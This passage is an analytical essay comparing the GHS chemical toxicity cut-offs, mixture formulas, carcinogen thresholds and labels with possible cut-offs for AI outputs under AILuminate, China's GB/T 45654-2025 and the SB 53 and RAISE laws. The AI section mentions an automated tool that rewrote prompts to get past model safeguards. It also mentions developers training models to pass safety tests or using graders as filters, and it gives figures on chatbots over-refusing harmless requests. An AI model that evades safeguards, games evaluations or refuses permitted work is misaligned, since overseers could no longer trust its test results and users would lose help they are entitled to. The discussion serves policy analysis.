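| Canadian workplaces | Very toxic: 50 or less | Toxic: above 50, up to 500 | None | Toxic |
| Transport, liquids | Packing group I: 5 or less | Packing group II: above 5, up to 50 | Packing group III: above 50, up to 500 | Packing group III |
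| Transport, solids | Packing group I: 5 or less | Packing group II: above 5, up to 50 | Packing group III: above 50, up to 200 | Not classified as toxic |

The GHS replaced these with five categories, with upper limits of 5, 50, 300, 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg. The substance at 250 mg/kg now belongs in Category 3, whether it is solid or liquid, in a factory or on a lorry.

### Where the five numbers came from

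The OECD group that wrote the criteria took the cut-off values from existing rules, both those of its member countries and those for transport. It could not derive them from toxicology, because nothing changes abruptly in a rat at 50 or 300 mg/kg.

The 5 mg/kg limit for Category 1 came from transport regulation. According to the OECD text, the value was used mainly by transport regulators, to assign packing groups. The EU, American and Canadian systems had no separate group for such extreme poisons, so they put a substance that killed at 2 mg/kg in the same band as one that killed at 20 mg/kg.

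The American agencies had favoured the limit of 50 over 25, under their rule of preferring the most protective existing value. The State Department notice does not identify the schemes behind the two numbers, but the bands above show that the EU used 25 and the United States and Canada used 50. The transport system also had a cut-off at 50, so of the four major systems only the EU's had to change its limit. The GHS made 50 the top of Category 2 rather than Category 1, but this made little difference to the Americans because both categories carry the word "Danger" and the statement "Fatal if swallowed".

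The cut-off at 300 is almost certainly the compromise that United Nations training slides trace to Japan. The slides do not give the number, but the other cut-offs were already in use. The major systems had cut-offs at 5, 50 and 2,000, and American rules for pesticides and consumer products had one at 5,000. None of them had one at 300. The EU ended its "toxic" band at 200, the North American workplace rules ended theirs at 500, and transport used 200 for solids and 500 for liquids.

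Japanese law does have a limit at 300 mg/kg. Osaka Prefecture's *毒物、劇物の判定基準について*, a guide to Japan's criteria for poisons, reproduces a 2017 notice that classes a substance as "poisonous" up to 50 mg/kg by mouth and "deleterious" from there up to 300. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025) kept 300 as the outer limit in its March 2025 criteria. Both documents are later than the GHS, so Japan could have copied the value from it. But Lube Media's comparison from 2000 lists a substance at 257 mg/kg as "toxic" in Japan, which fits a limit of 300 and rules out 200 or 250, so the Japanese value was almost certainly 300.

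The number was convenient because it lay between the European 200 and the North American 500, so neither side had to accept the other's figure, and because a large chemical-producing country could show that it worked in practice.

The remaining two limits match older ones. The EU's "harmful" band ended at 2,000, and 5,000 was the American limit for pesticides and consumer products. The OECD text does not explain either choice, though it describes the five categories as a way to accommodate existing systems.

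The oral limits have not changed since, but one of the limits for inhaled gases has. The gas limits are based on the concentration that kills half the animals in four hours. In the United Nations (2002) draft, Category 4 for gases ended at 5,000 parts per million. By the third edition, whose health chapters are in the United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009), it ended at 20,000. A gas that killed half the animals at 10,000 parts per million was therefore outside Category 4 in the 2002 draft but inside it by the third edition.

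Older inhalation tests often lasted one hour instead of four. Classifiers can still use the results, without repeating the tests, by dividing them by two for gases and vapours and by four for dusts and mists. A gas with a one-hour figure of 4,000 parts per million therefore counts as 2,000, which puts it in Category 3.

### Whether protection fell

Comparing the old bands with the new ones shows whether the negotiators kept their first principle, that protection should not fall.

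| Oral LD50 and setting | Before the GHS | Under the GHS | Change in the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg/kg, EU | Toxic | Category 2, fatal | Stronger |
| 250 mg/kg, EU | Harmful | Category 3, toxic | Stronger |
| 250 mg/kg, solid in transport | Not classified | Category 3 | New |
| 1,000 mg/kg, US workplace | Not covered | Category 4, harmful | New |
| 400 mg/kg, US workplace | Toxic | Category 4, harmful | Weaker |
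| 400 mg/kg, liquid in transport | Packing group III | Category 4, which transport leaves out | Lost |

In the EU, no substance moved to a less severe band on this scale. Some moved to a more severe one, and the outer limit stayed at 2,000 mg/kg. American workers gained warnings about everything between 500 and 2,000 mg/kg, but substances between 300 and 500 mg/kg were given a milder word. Most people would call that an improvement overall, although workers who handle only substances in that lower range might disagree.

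The transport cut-off is harder to defend. Carriers used to treat a liquid with an LD50 of 400 mg/kg as toxic, but by the time of the ILO draft of February 2001, transport labelling was to stop at 300 mg/kg. The change added solids between 200 and 300 mg/kg but dropped liquids between 300 and 500 mg/kg, which broke the promise not to reduce protection. Under the building block rules, transport regulators could keep those liquids only by adopting all of Category 4, which would have brought in every substance up to 2,000 mg/kg.

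The American rule would have prevented this loss. If the negotiators had taken the most protective existing value for the "toxic" band, as the Americans had argued for the "highly toxic" one, they would have chosen 500. The EU would then have had to classify as toxic many substances that it had called harmful. So the negotiators followed the rule at 50, where only the EU had to change its value, but not at 300, where everyone did. The OECD's own description of the result is more modest than the first principle. The OECD writes of integrating the existing criteria to maintain "a high level of protection", which is compatible with some losses.

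### Category 5 and the limit on animal testing

Category 5 covers substances that are not very toxic but may endanger vulnerable people in some circumstances. Their LD50 is expected to be between 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg. The category is optional, and the current EU criteria, given in REACHOnline's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*, do not include it.

Testing whether a substance belongs in Category 5 would require a laboratory to give animals very large doses of something that probably would not hurt anyone. A dose of 5,000 mg/kg is equivalent to a 70-kilogram adult swallowing 350 grams. The GHS therefore discourages animal tests in this range. A company should consider one only when there is a strong likelihood that the result would bear directly on protecting human health.

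Instead, the classifier works with what is already known. Existing evidence that the LD50 lies in the range is enough. If there is none, and no more severe category fits, a substance still enters Category 5 on any of these grounds:

- reliable information shows significant toxic effects in people;
- any animal died in a test at doses up to the Category 4 limit;
- experts confirm significant signs of illness at those doses, other than diarrhoea, raised fur or an ungroomed coat;
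- experts confirm reliable information from other animal studies that points to significant acute effects.

Suppose a laboratory gives five rats 2,000 mg/kg and one dies. The LD50 is probably above 2,000, so Category 4 does not apply, but the single death puts the substance in Category 5 without another experiment.

The drawback is that classification in Category 5 depends partly on whether a substance has been tested. Two substances could be equally toxic, at 4,000 mg/kg, and only the one with an old test on file would get the warning. The negotiators accepted this inconsistency to spare animals from testing, and it does less harm in the mildest category than it would in any other. They also gave Category 5 no figures for inhalation, only "equivalent" doses, so authorities that want numerical inhalation limits may have to set their own.

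### Calculating the toxicity of a mixture

For an untested product, the classifier usually has to calculate acute toxicity from the ingredients:

100 / ATEmix = Σ (Ci / ATEi)

Ci is an ingredient's percentage and ATEi is its acute toxicity estimate. If a product contains 10% of an ingredient at 40 mg/kg in a non-toxic base such as water, the sum of Ci / ATEi is 10 / 40 = 0.25, so ATEmix is 100 / 0.25 = 400 mg/kg. This puts the product in Category 4, although the ingredient alone is in Category 2.

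A dose of 400 mg of this product contains 40 mg of the ingredient, which is one lethal dose by the LD50 measure. With several toxic ingredients, the formula adds the fractions of a lethal dose that each one supplies. It assumes the effects add together, so it will underestimate the danger if one ingredient makes another more poisonous.

The United Nations text also has rules for missing information, and they can change the answer considerably:

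| Product, with water as the rest | Sum of C / ATE | ATEmix, mg/kg | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at 40 mg/kg | 0.25 | 400 | 4 |
| 20% at 200 mg/kg | 0.10 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Both of these ingredients | 0.35 | 286 | 3 |
| 10% of an ingredient known only to be in Category 2 | 2.00 | 50 | 2 |
| 10% at 40 mg/kg and 30% of an ingredient with no data | 0.25 | 280 | 3 |

In the third row, either ingredient alone would put the product in Category 4, but together they put it in Category 3, so the classifier has to add their contributions.

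In the fourth row, the manufacturer knows its ingredient's category but not its LD50. The GHS supplies a stand-in value for each category, and for Category 2 it is 5 mg/kg, the bottom of the band. The ingredient may be the same as in the first row, yet the product ends up two categories more severe. The stand-in values are deliberately cautious, which gives a manufacturer that wants a milder label a good reason to get the real figure from its supplier.

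The last row covers ingredients without usable data. If they make up more than 10% of the product, the classifier subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. Here that leaves 70, and 70 / 0.25 is 280. In effect, this is the same as assuming that the unknown part is as toxic as the known part. At 10% or less, the classifier makes no correction. In either case, if such an ingredient makes up at least 1% of the product, the supplier should state what percentage of the product has unknown toxicity.

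Classifiers can normally ignore ingredients below 1%, unless they have reason to think a smaller amount matters. For example, a poison with an LD50 of 2 mg/kg, present at 0.5%, contributes 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 to the sum, as much as the 10% ingredient in the first row.

Countries can share a formula but use its result differently. Japan's poison law covered products that contained even traces of certain deleterious substances, unless regulators had set an exempt concentration. Setting one usually required tests on the product, which companies had seldom carried out. A 2007 government proposal to revise the criteria, *毒物劇物の判定基準の改正について*, introduced the GHS calculation to set these concentrations but added a tenfold safety factor. Under the formula alone, a solution of the substance at 250 mg/kg leaves Category 3 once its concentration falls below about 83%. With a tenfold margin over the limit of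 300 mg/kg, the concentration would have to fall to about 8% before Japan exempted the solution. The health ministry later revised the tenfold rule, according to the notice *「毒物劇物の判定基準」の改定について*.

### Two thresholds for the same ingredient

The formula does not work for carcinogens, because their categories reflect the strength of the evidence rather than a lethal dose. Whoever classifies the product instead compares each ingredient's percentage with a threshold. They do not add the percentages of different ingredients together, so a product with 0.6% each of two suspected carcinogens does not reach a threshold of 1%.

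The GHS also ranks evidence differently depending on the hazard. For acute toxicity, a test on the whole product takes priority over the calculation. For cancer, genetic damage and harm to reproduction, classification starts with the ingredients, and a test on the product can change the result only case by case. OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.1200*, part of the American workplace rule, makes the same exception for these three hazards. A test on a product with 0.1% of a carcinogen could easily find no tumours just because the dose was so small. The GHS accepts a test on the product only if it is conclusive given its dose, length and sensitivity.

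On genetic damage, the negotiators agreed on one threshold for each category, 0.1% for Category 1 and 1% for Category 2. On known and presumed carcinogens they agreed on 0.1%. For suspected carcinogens and for substances that harm reproduction, they could not agree on a single number and printed two:

| Ingredient | Data sheet required from | Label generally expected from |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected carcinogen (Category 2) | 0.1% | 1% |
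| Known or presumed reproductive toxicant (Category 1) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Suspected reproductive toxicant (Category 2) | 0.1% | 3% |
| Substance with effects through breastfeeding | 0.1% | 0.3% |

At concentrations between the two cut-off values, every authority would require the information on the safety data sheet, but each could decide whether to require a label warning too. For example, a glue with 0.5% of a suspected carcinogen needs a data sheet that mentions it in every country that adopts the category, but whether the tube must carry a cancer warning depends on the country.

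A footnote in the GHS calls this a "compromise classification scheme" that takes account of differences in how existing systems communicated hazards. It says that few mixtures should be affected, that only the warnings on labels will differ, and that national practice should gradually converge.

The first is a forecast, and the footnote gives no count to support it. In 2019 the chemical industry's international association, ICCA, still listed the cut-offs for mixtures among the reasons national requirements differed. The second is more reassuring for workers, who can consult the data sheet, than for someone who buys the glue in a shop. The disagreement affects the shop buyer most, because that reader has the least other information.

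The third has not come true so far. The 2023 United Nations text has the same footnote and thresholds for these hazards as the 2009 edition.

The chapter on allergies suggests one way to replace two thresholds with one. Substances that cause skin allergies also had thresholds of 0.1% and 1%. The 2009 edition lets classifiers with enough data separate strong sensitisers from weaker ones, with a threshold of 0.1% for the strong and 1% for the rest. The two thresholds remain only for substances that nobody has sorted this way. Something similar might work for carcinogens if experts could agree on how to measure their potency. In 2009 the carcinogen chapter said that methods for estimating potency still had to be worked out, and the 2023 edition repeats the sentence.

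More recent revisions seem to have focused on other matters. *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*, a summary of the September 2025 edition by the software company Trace One, mentions changes on aerosols and on skin allergy tests without animals, but none to these thresholds. The consultancy CIRS Group says the July 2026 draft amendments for the twelfth edition deal with physical hazards and precautionary statements, so the double thresholds will probably remain after that edition too.

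## What a cut-off value for AI outputs could measure

The chemical negotiators could compromise on 300 mg/kg, between 200 and 500, because all three numbers were doses. Some current AI thresholds measure how often a system produces forbidden outputs, while others measure how severe the harm is or how capable the model is. There is no midpoint between a percentage of responses and a number of deaths, so AI negotiators would have to choose what to measure before arguing about where to set the cut-off.

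### How often a system produces forbidden outputs

AILuminate, the MLCommons chatbot test, converts a system's violation rate into one of five grades, both overall and for each hazard category. The top grade depends on the rate alone. For the other four, testers divide the system's rate by that of a reference system.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of 0.1% or less |
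| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Ghosh and colleagues take the reference from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They use the worse of the two scores, so at least two such models always earn Good or better. The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover 15 systems from the 2024 generation. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

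China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 uses fixed percentages. According to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), at least 90% of a model's responses must be free of all 31 listed risks. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software such as keyword filters grades at least 1,000 more. Assessors also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

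The Chinese standard therefore allows a violation rate of 10%, a hundred times the limit for AILuminate's top grade. This doesn't make it a hundred times more lenient, because the two tests use different questions and categories. The Chinese limit is also a minimum requirement for every provider, while AILuminate's is a target that none of the 15 systems reached.

### How grave the harm is

American state laws set thresholds by casualties and damage. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime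 without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the casualty figure at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), adopts California's more protective figure of 50 and keeps the $1 billion figure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since copied the definition almost word for word, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains, so three legislatures have now agreed on a cut-off for severity.

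These numbers would be hard to use for classifying outputs. The casualties from a chatbot's reply depend on what a reader does with it, so nobody can count them from the text alone. The laws cover risks that are "foreseeable and material" but give no probability for either word. They also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. A set of instructions could therefore stop counting towards the threshold once someone posts them online, whereas a chemical's toxicity doesn't depend on how widely it is available.

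The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies as much as that of "highly toxic" once did. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, which is tens of thousands of times the figure in the state laws.

Researchers who study AI incidents have proposed scales with several levels, such as the five-level scale in MIT's incident tracker. Vei and colleagues rank harms using people's annotations of reported incidents, then calculate how concentrated each type is with a variant of the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated. The order of the categories stayed the same when the researchers rearranged the severity ranking or added errors to the annotations.

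A ranking like this can help a regulator set priorities, and it could supply the order of categories within a hazard class. But level 4 is worse than level 3 by some unknown amount, so an evaluator cannot add up several lesser harms the way a chemist adds up fractions of a lethal dose.

### How capable the model is

Developers of the most advanced models publish safety policies that tie precautions to a model's capabilities. Chin treats such capabilities as the hazard itself, because a model's capability in pathogen biology can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Capability is closer in concept to a chemical's intrinsic properties than any other quantity now in use.

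It also has the fewest numbers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. One threshold in the 2024 version was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make a weapon of mass destruction. The words "significantly" and "basic" leave much to the company's judgement.

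The thresholds also change. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, was already version 3.4. Its main sections cover a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix.

SB 53 leaves these thresholds to the developers. A large developer must publish the ones it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, follow its own framework, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. The chemical equivalent would be a law requiring every manufacturer to define "highly toxic" for itself and then keep to that definition. SB 53 makes developers more open, but two developers with equally capable models could still classify them differently.

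The same statute does set one precise threshold, applying only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York and Illinois laws use the same figure. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds it, and the result does not depend on which questions a tester chooses. But computing power is only a proxy for capability. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

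### Why none of these is an LD50

Repeated measurements of a substance's LD50 by the same method should give roughly the same result, even in different laboratories. A chatbot's violation rate is much less stable because it depends on which prompts the tester chooses. Suppose a chatbot gives 12 forbidden responses to 1,000 prompts, a rate of 1.2%. If the tester adds 1,000 questions about cooking and the chatbot answers them harmlessly, the rate falls to 0.6%, even though the chatbot has not changed.

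Harder prompts have the opposite effect. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which a tool rewrote prompts to get around a model's safeguards, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that when MLCommons later tested 39 text models with adversarial prompts, 35 received lower grades than before.

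A system's grade can also depend on the language it is tested in. In English, Google's Gemma 2 9b was Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation was Good. In the French results from MLCommons, the two swapped grades. A shared cut-off would therefore need a shared set of prompts in each language, with an agreed mix of easy and hard ones.

AI systems also change after testing. The same Mistral model was only Fair in English without the moderation filter, so a company that switched the filter off would lose a grade without changing the model. China's standard requires providers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates. An international classification would need a similar procedure, and would have to tie each result to a version, a configuration and a date.

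Developers can also train a model to pass the test. MLCommons keeps its 12,000 official prompts secret and gives developers a separate practice set of the same size. It also conceals the details of its automatic graders, because a developer with those details could use the graders as a filter and get a perfect score. The Chinese standard, by contrast, suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but unless the provider keeps the training questions separate from the assessment questions, the model may get a high pass rate only because it has learnt those particular answers.

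Publishing a method for measuring toxicity does not help a chemical pass, but a set of test prompts soon loses its value once published. Keeping the prompts secret would be awkward in an international system, because governments would have to trust whoever held the official set, and a developer with a poor grade would have limited means of checking that grade.

Capability tests can also mislead, usually by understating what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task shows that the model is capable of it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a more skilful tester.

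### How many prompts a cut-off needs

Even with a fixed model and an agreed source of prompts, a test gives only an estimate. Suppose a system produces no violations in n prompts. The highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which a clean result would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small rates, p is close to 3 / n, so with 3,000 prompts the limit is about 0.1%. A system with a true violation rate of 0.1% would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of producing no violations across all 3,000 prompts.

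When there are some violations, testers can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. Here p is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table applies these formulas to several results and a hypothetical cut-off of 1%.

| Violations | Prompts | Observed rate | Plausible true rate | Side of a 1% line |
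|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | up to 1.0% | Just below |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | up to 0.1% | Below |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.7% to 2.1% | Unknown |
| 120 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.0% to 1.4% | Just above |

Finding 12 violations in 1,000 prompts is not enough to tell whether the system is above or below the cut-off. That would take about 10,000 prompts, and even then the result would be close.

Both existing schemes have this problem. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts for each hazard category, so a system meets the 0.1% limit with one violation in a category but fails with two. A system with none could still have a true rate of up to 0.3%. The overall grade is more precise because it uses 12,000 prompts, but the grading rule allows 12 violations, while 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% would require six or fewer.

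Under the Chinese standard, a model that gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions has a true violation rate somewhere between 8% and 12%. The results for single risks are much less precise. The smallest allowed question bank has 2,000 questions, and some risks may have only 20, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten questions on each of those risks. If all ten answers on one risk were acceptable, the true violation rate for that risk could still be 26%.

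These intervals cover only sampling error, and they assume that the prompts are independent. A thousand variations on 50 basic questions provide less information than a thousand different questions. Grading errors can matter more. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error in AILuminate, whose automatic graders are more likely to mark a safe response as a violation than to pass a harmful one. If the graders wrongly marked 1% of safe responses as violations, a flawless system would show about ten violations in 1,000 prompts, so a score of 12 would be little evidence of real violations. Human graders also disagree with one another.

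Negotiators would need a rule for results whose uncertainty interval includes a cut-off. They could be as cautious as the GHS is with its stand-in values for ingredients, and put an AI system into the more severe category unless its whole interval lay below the cut-off. A developer that wanted a milder classification could pay for a larger test. The rule would favour large companies, which can afford more testing, so a public body might have to pay for small companies' tests.

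### Absolute and relative cut-offs

A relative grade can change even when the system stays the same. Suppose the reference rate is 2% and a chatbot's rate is 2.4%. The ratio is 1.2, which earns a grade of Good. If the best small models improve over the next year and the reference rate falls to 0.8%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 3 and a grade of Poor. Ghosh and colleagues intend something like this, since they expect the reference to improve and raise the standard. A relative grade is useful to a buyer who wants to know which chatbots are safer than most, but it would work badly in a law because a company could not tell from its own test results whether it would comply next year.

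But relative cut-offs handle some problems better than absolute ones. If a new set of prompts doubles every system's violation rate, the ratios stay the same and so do the relative grades. With a fixed cut-off of 1%, many systems that used to pass would fail. Errors by the automatic graders also affect the reference and the tested system alike, so part of the bias cancels out.

Using a ratio adds uncertainty. If a system and the reference each have 12 violations in 1,000 prompts, the ratio is 1. But if the two results are independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 0.45 to 2.2, which spans the grades from Very Good to Fair. Giving both systems the same prompts, as AILuminate does, should narrow that range somewhat.

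Freezing the reference would be a reasonable compromise. Because the reference models have fairly open weights, testers could keep exact copies and run them alongside every new system, much as laboratories use a standard sample to check their instruments. A cut-off of "half the rate of the 2026 reference" would then change only if the negotiators agreed to change it. They could also replace the secret prompts without changing what the grade meant, provided the new prompts were harder or easier for all systems to a similar degree.

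Grading a model against its competitors makes no sense for the most serious outputs. A model that gives out working recipes for nerve agents is dangerous even if its competitors give out twice as many.

### Shared bands with national action levels

An AI taxonomy could extend the idea behind the double thresholds for suspected carcinogens. All countries would use the same bands, and each would decide what to do about a system in a given band. Here is how it might work for fraud:

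| Band | Violation rate on the shared test | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10% | Bans release | Bans release |
| 2 | Above 1%, up to 10% | Bans release | Requires a public warning |
| 3 | Above 0.1%, up to 1% | Requires a public warning | Requires publication of the result |
| 4 | 0.1% or less | No action | No action |

The outer limits of the bands are numbers already in use, 10% from China and 0.1% from AILuminate. The OECD group chose its cut-offs for toxicity in roughly the same way. Before fixing the bands, the negotiators would have to test a sample of systems on the shared prompts, because a system with a 10% rate on the Chinese questions might have a very different rate on the shared ones. Once they had fixed the bands, Country B could change its policy without retesting anything, and Country A could read Country B's results.

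The American states have a similar arrangement for severity. They use the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, but attach different duties to them.

| State | Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
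| Illinois | 72 hours | Every year, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A developer can therefore assess a model against one definition and then look up what each state requires. The states had an easier task than national governments would, since they share a legal tradition, regulate many of the same companies, and had a finished text to copy.

Bands based on rates work best for harms that are common and individually limited, such as fraud or defamation. They are falsely reassuring for weapons, because a system in Band 4 could still answer a thousand out of a million requests for weapons instructions. It would be better to test whether the model can give working instructions at all, and a single confirmed success should be enough for the most severe category. The category would depend on the content of the output, such as whether it gives working instructions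 or only partial help, and the violation rate would appear beside it as additional information.

### The most protective value and over-refusal

The American rule of taking the most protective existing value would select 0.1% over 10% if it were applied to violation rates. But a chatbot can reach 0% by refusing every request, and it would earn an Excellent on AILuminate. The test's prompts all come from imagined users with malicious or vulnerable intent, so it contains no harmless questions that would show the chatbot refuses those too.

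Excessive caution does less harm in chemical labelling than in chatbots' answers. Needless warnings may lead people to ignore warnings, but customers can still buy the product. When a chatbot refuses to answer a harmless question, the user gets no help, and the refusal is sometimes dangerous. For example, someone who asks how much paracetamol is safe to take with a cold remedy is safer with a correct answer than with a refusal.

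The Chinese standard is the only one of these schemes that sets numerical limits. A system exactly at those limits would answer 5% of harmful requests and refuse 5% of harmless ones. If it received a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, it would answer 50 harmful requests and refuse 49,950 harmless ones. The number of refusals would probably be lower in practice, because the questions that a model must answer in the test are on sensitive subjects, and most real requests are not. If a stricter filter reduced the harmful answers from 50 to ten but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5% to 6%, the system would refuse another 9,990 harmless requests a day, or about 250 for each harmful answer prevented.

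Most people would accept more refusals of legitimate requests to keep nerve-agent instructions from a would-be poisoner, but few would accept them to stop a chatbot from giving tax advice without a disclaimer. The most protective cut-off value is therefore a sensible default for weapons and child sexual abuse material, where few legitimate users lose anything. For other categories, negotiators should set limits on violations and refusals together, and make each system meet both on the same day and in the same configuration. Otherwise a developer could use a strict filter for the violations test and a loose one for the refusals test.

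They would then have to agree on which questions a system must answer. The Chinese list has to include questions about the country's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so that a provider cannot pass by avoiding politics. An American delegation would probably want questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests on the shared list, but a Chinese delegation would probably want them on the list of questions to refuse.

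## Agreeing on labels and data sheets

Once the OECD and the transport experts had defined a hazard category, the ILO's working group had to give it a symbol, a signal word and a hazard statement. In February 2001, three months before the meeting meant to settle the remaining issues, much of this was still undecided. The ILO draft used "Danger" for the severe categories but printed "Caution or Warning" for the milder ones, because the group had not yet chosen between them. Some hazards had "a symbol yet to be determined", and the page for the standard symbols contained empty boxes.

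| Hazard | Draft of February 2001 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxicity by mouth, Category 1 | Skull, Danger, "May be fatal if swallowed" | Skull, Danger, "Fatal if swallowed" |
| Acute toxicity by mouth, Category 4 | Symbol undecided, Caution or Warning, "Harmful if swallowed" | Exclamation mark, Warning, "Harmful if swallowed" |
| Carcinogen, Category 1 | Exclamation mark or a new symbol, Danger, "Causes cancer" | New health hazard symbol, Danger, "May cause cancer" |
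| Carcinogen, Category 2 | Symbol undecided, Caution or Warning, "May cause cancer" | New health hazard symbol, Warning, "Suspected of causing cancer" |

The negotiators made the poison warning blunter and worded the cancer warning more cautiously. "May cause cancer", which the draft used for suspected carcinogens, now applies to known and presumed ones (Category 1). This wording fits the evidence better because some Category 1 substances have caused cancer only in animals, but someone who doesn't know the scheme may take it for a mild warning.

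The group started with existing phrases, including the EU's standard phrases and those in national rules and a set of international safety cards available in many languages. It then considered which phrases would keep their meaning in translation and which readers understood. The final text has nine symbols, seven of them from the transport rules. The other two are the exclamation mark and the health hazard symbol, a human silhouette with a star-shaped burst on the chest.

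Outside transport, the diamond around each symbol has a red frame, but an authority may allow a black one on packages that will not be exported, which spares local suppliers the cost of printing in colour. Transport regulators kept their own coloured diamonds. When a label has one of these, the supplier leaves off the GHS pictogram for the same hazard, so a drum of solvent doesn't carry two flame symbols.

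### What suppliers may and may not change

The ILO's drafters allowed no variation in symbols and signal words, reasoning that any other than the assigned one would make the label wrong. They allowed more flexibility in the hazard statement because a supplier might know something more specific about the hazard. Suppliers could add to the standard statement, within the limits already described for national additions, but could not replace it.

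Precautionary statements are even less standardised. The United Nations text lists examples, such as advice on gloves, and lets the labeller or the authority choose among them. It describes these statements as "not fully harmonized" and leaves further standardisation until countries have more experience.

The GHS also has rules for products with several hazards. If one hazard calls for "Danger", the label omits "Warning". A label with the skull and crossbones omits the exclamation mark for lesser toxic hazards. But the label normally keeps all the hazard statements, apart from obvious duplicates, so the reader can still see the milder hazards.

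An AI label could use the same division. Regulators would fix the category names, grades and symbols, so a developer could not replace "gives instructions for self-harm" with "may discuss sensitive topics". Developers could add details, such as the languages in which a chatbot performs worst.

### The data sheet and trade secrets

The 16 headings of the safety data sheet caused less trouble, probably because an international standard from 1994 already used them. The draft put the ingredients second and the hazards third, but the final text swaps them, so a worker who opens the sheet sees the hazards before the chemical names.

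The contents of the data sheet were harder to settle. The narrower of two options in the draft would have put the hazard classification and warning statements under the fifteenth heading, "Regulatory information". The final text puts them under the second heading and lists minimum contents for every heading. If a required item is unavailable or doesn't apply, the supplier has to state this, so readers can tell a missing test from a good result.

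Suppliers also wanted to protect their recipes. Both the draft and the final text limit secrecy to the names of ingredients and their concentrations, and both require the supplier to state that it has withheld something. Regulators can obtain the information on request, as can doctors in an emergency. The draft also ruled out secrecy for carcinogens, substances that damage genes or reproduction, and substances that cause allergies when inhaled. Under the final text, authorities are only asked to consider whether some chemicals should be ineligible.

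Because of that change, a supplier may be able to keep workers from learning which carcinogen is in a glue, but it must still tell them that the glue may cause cancer.

### Testing whether people understand the label

The ILO group commissioned the University of Cape Town to develop a method for testing labels. The method has 11 modules and is designed particularly for workers and consumers in developing countries, including people who cannot read.

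Focus groups first check that the questions make sense locally. Interviewers then show people realistic labels on containers of invented chemicals and ask what they remember, what each symbol means and which hazard seems worst. In one module, people handle a supposed chemical while observers record whether they take precautions. The same exercise compares data sheets with a health hazard heading to sheets that put the same facts under regulatory information, a choice similar to the one in the draft.

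A panel grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or opposite in meaning, with a separate code for people who don't know. An opposite answer counts as a "critical confusion" because it could lead someone to do something dangerous. For the main interviews, the method recommends at least 100 people from each group of ordinary workers or consumers, with repeat tests after one month and 12 months. It excludes university students, whom earlier researchers had overused.

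*Chemical Hazard Communication Comprehensibility in South Africa* (London, Dalvie and Rother, 2012) reports a 2003 survey of workers and consumers in two provinces that used a version of this method. *Demographic determinants of chemical safety information recall in workers and consumers* describes 315 workers and 87 consumers in two provinces, probably from the same survey. Ta, Mokhtar and colleagues studied 150 Malaysian industrial workers (*Analysis of the Comprehensibility of Chemical Hazard Communication Tools*). Eurobarometer's *Chemical safety* covers 27,929 people across the EU in late 2016. Mehrifar, Ramezanifar and colleagues tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran (*Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards*, 2023).

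| Study | Best understood | Least understood |
|---|---|---|
| London and colleagues | Skull 98%, flame 93% | Most symbols below 75%, with critical confusions over corrosion and compressed gas |
| Ta and colleagues | Flame 99.3% | Compressed gas 27.3% |
| Eurobarometer, four symbols only | Flame 96%, environment 83% | Exclamation mark 17% |
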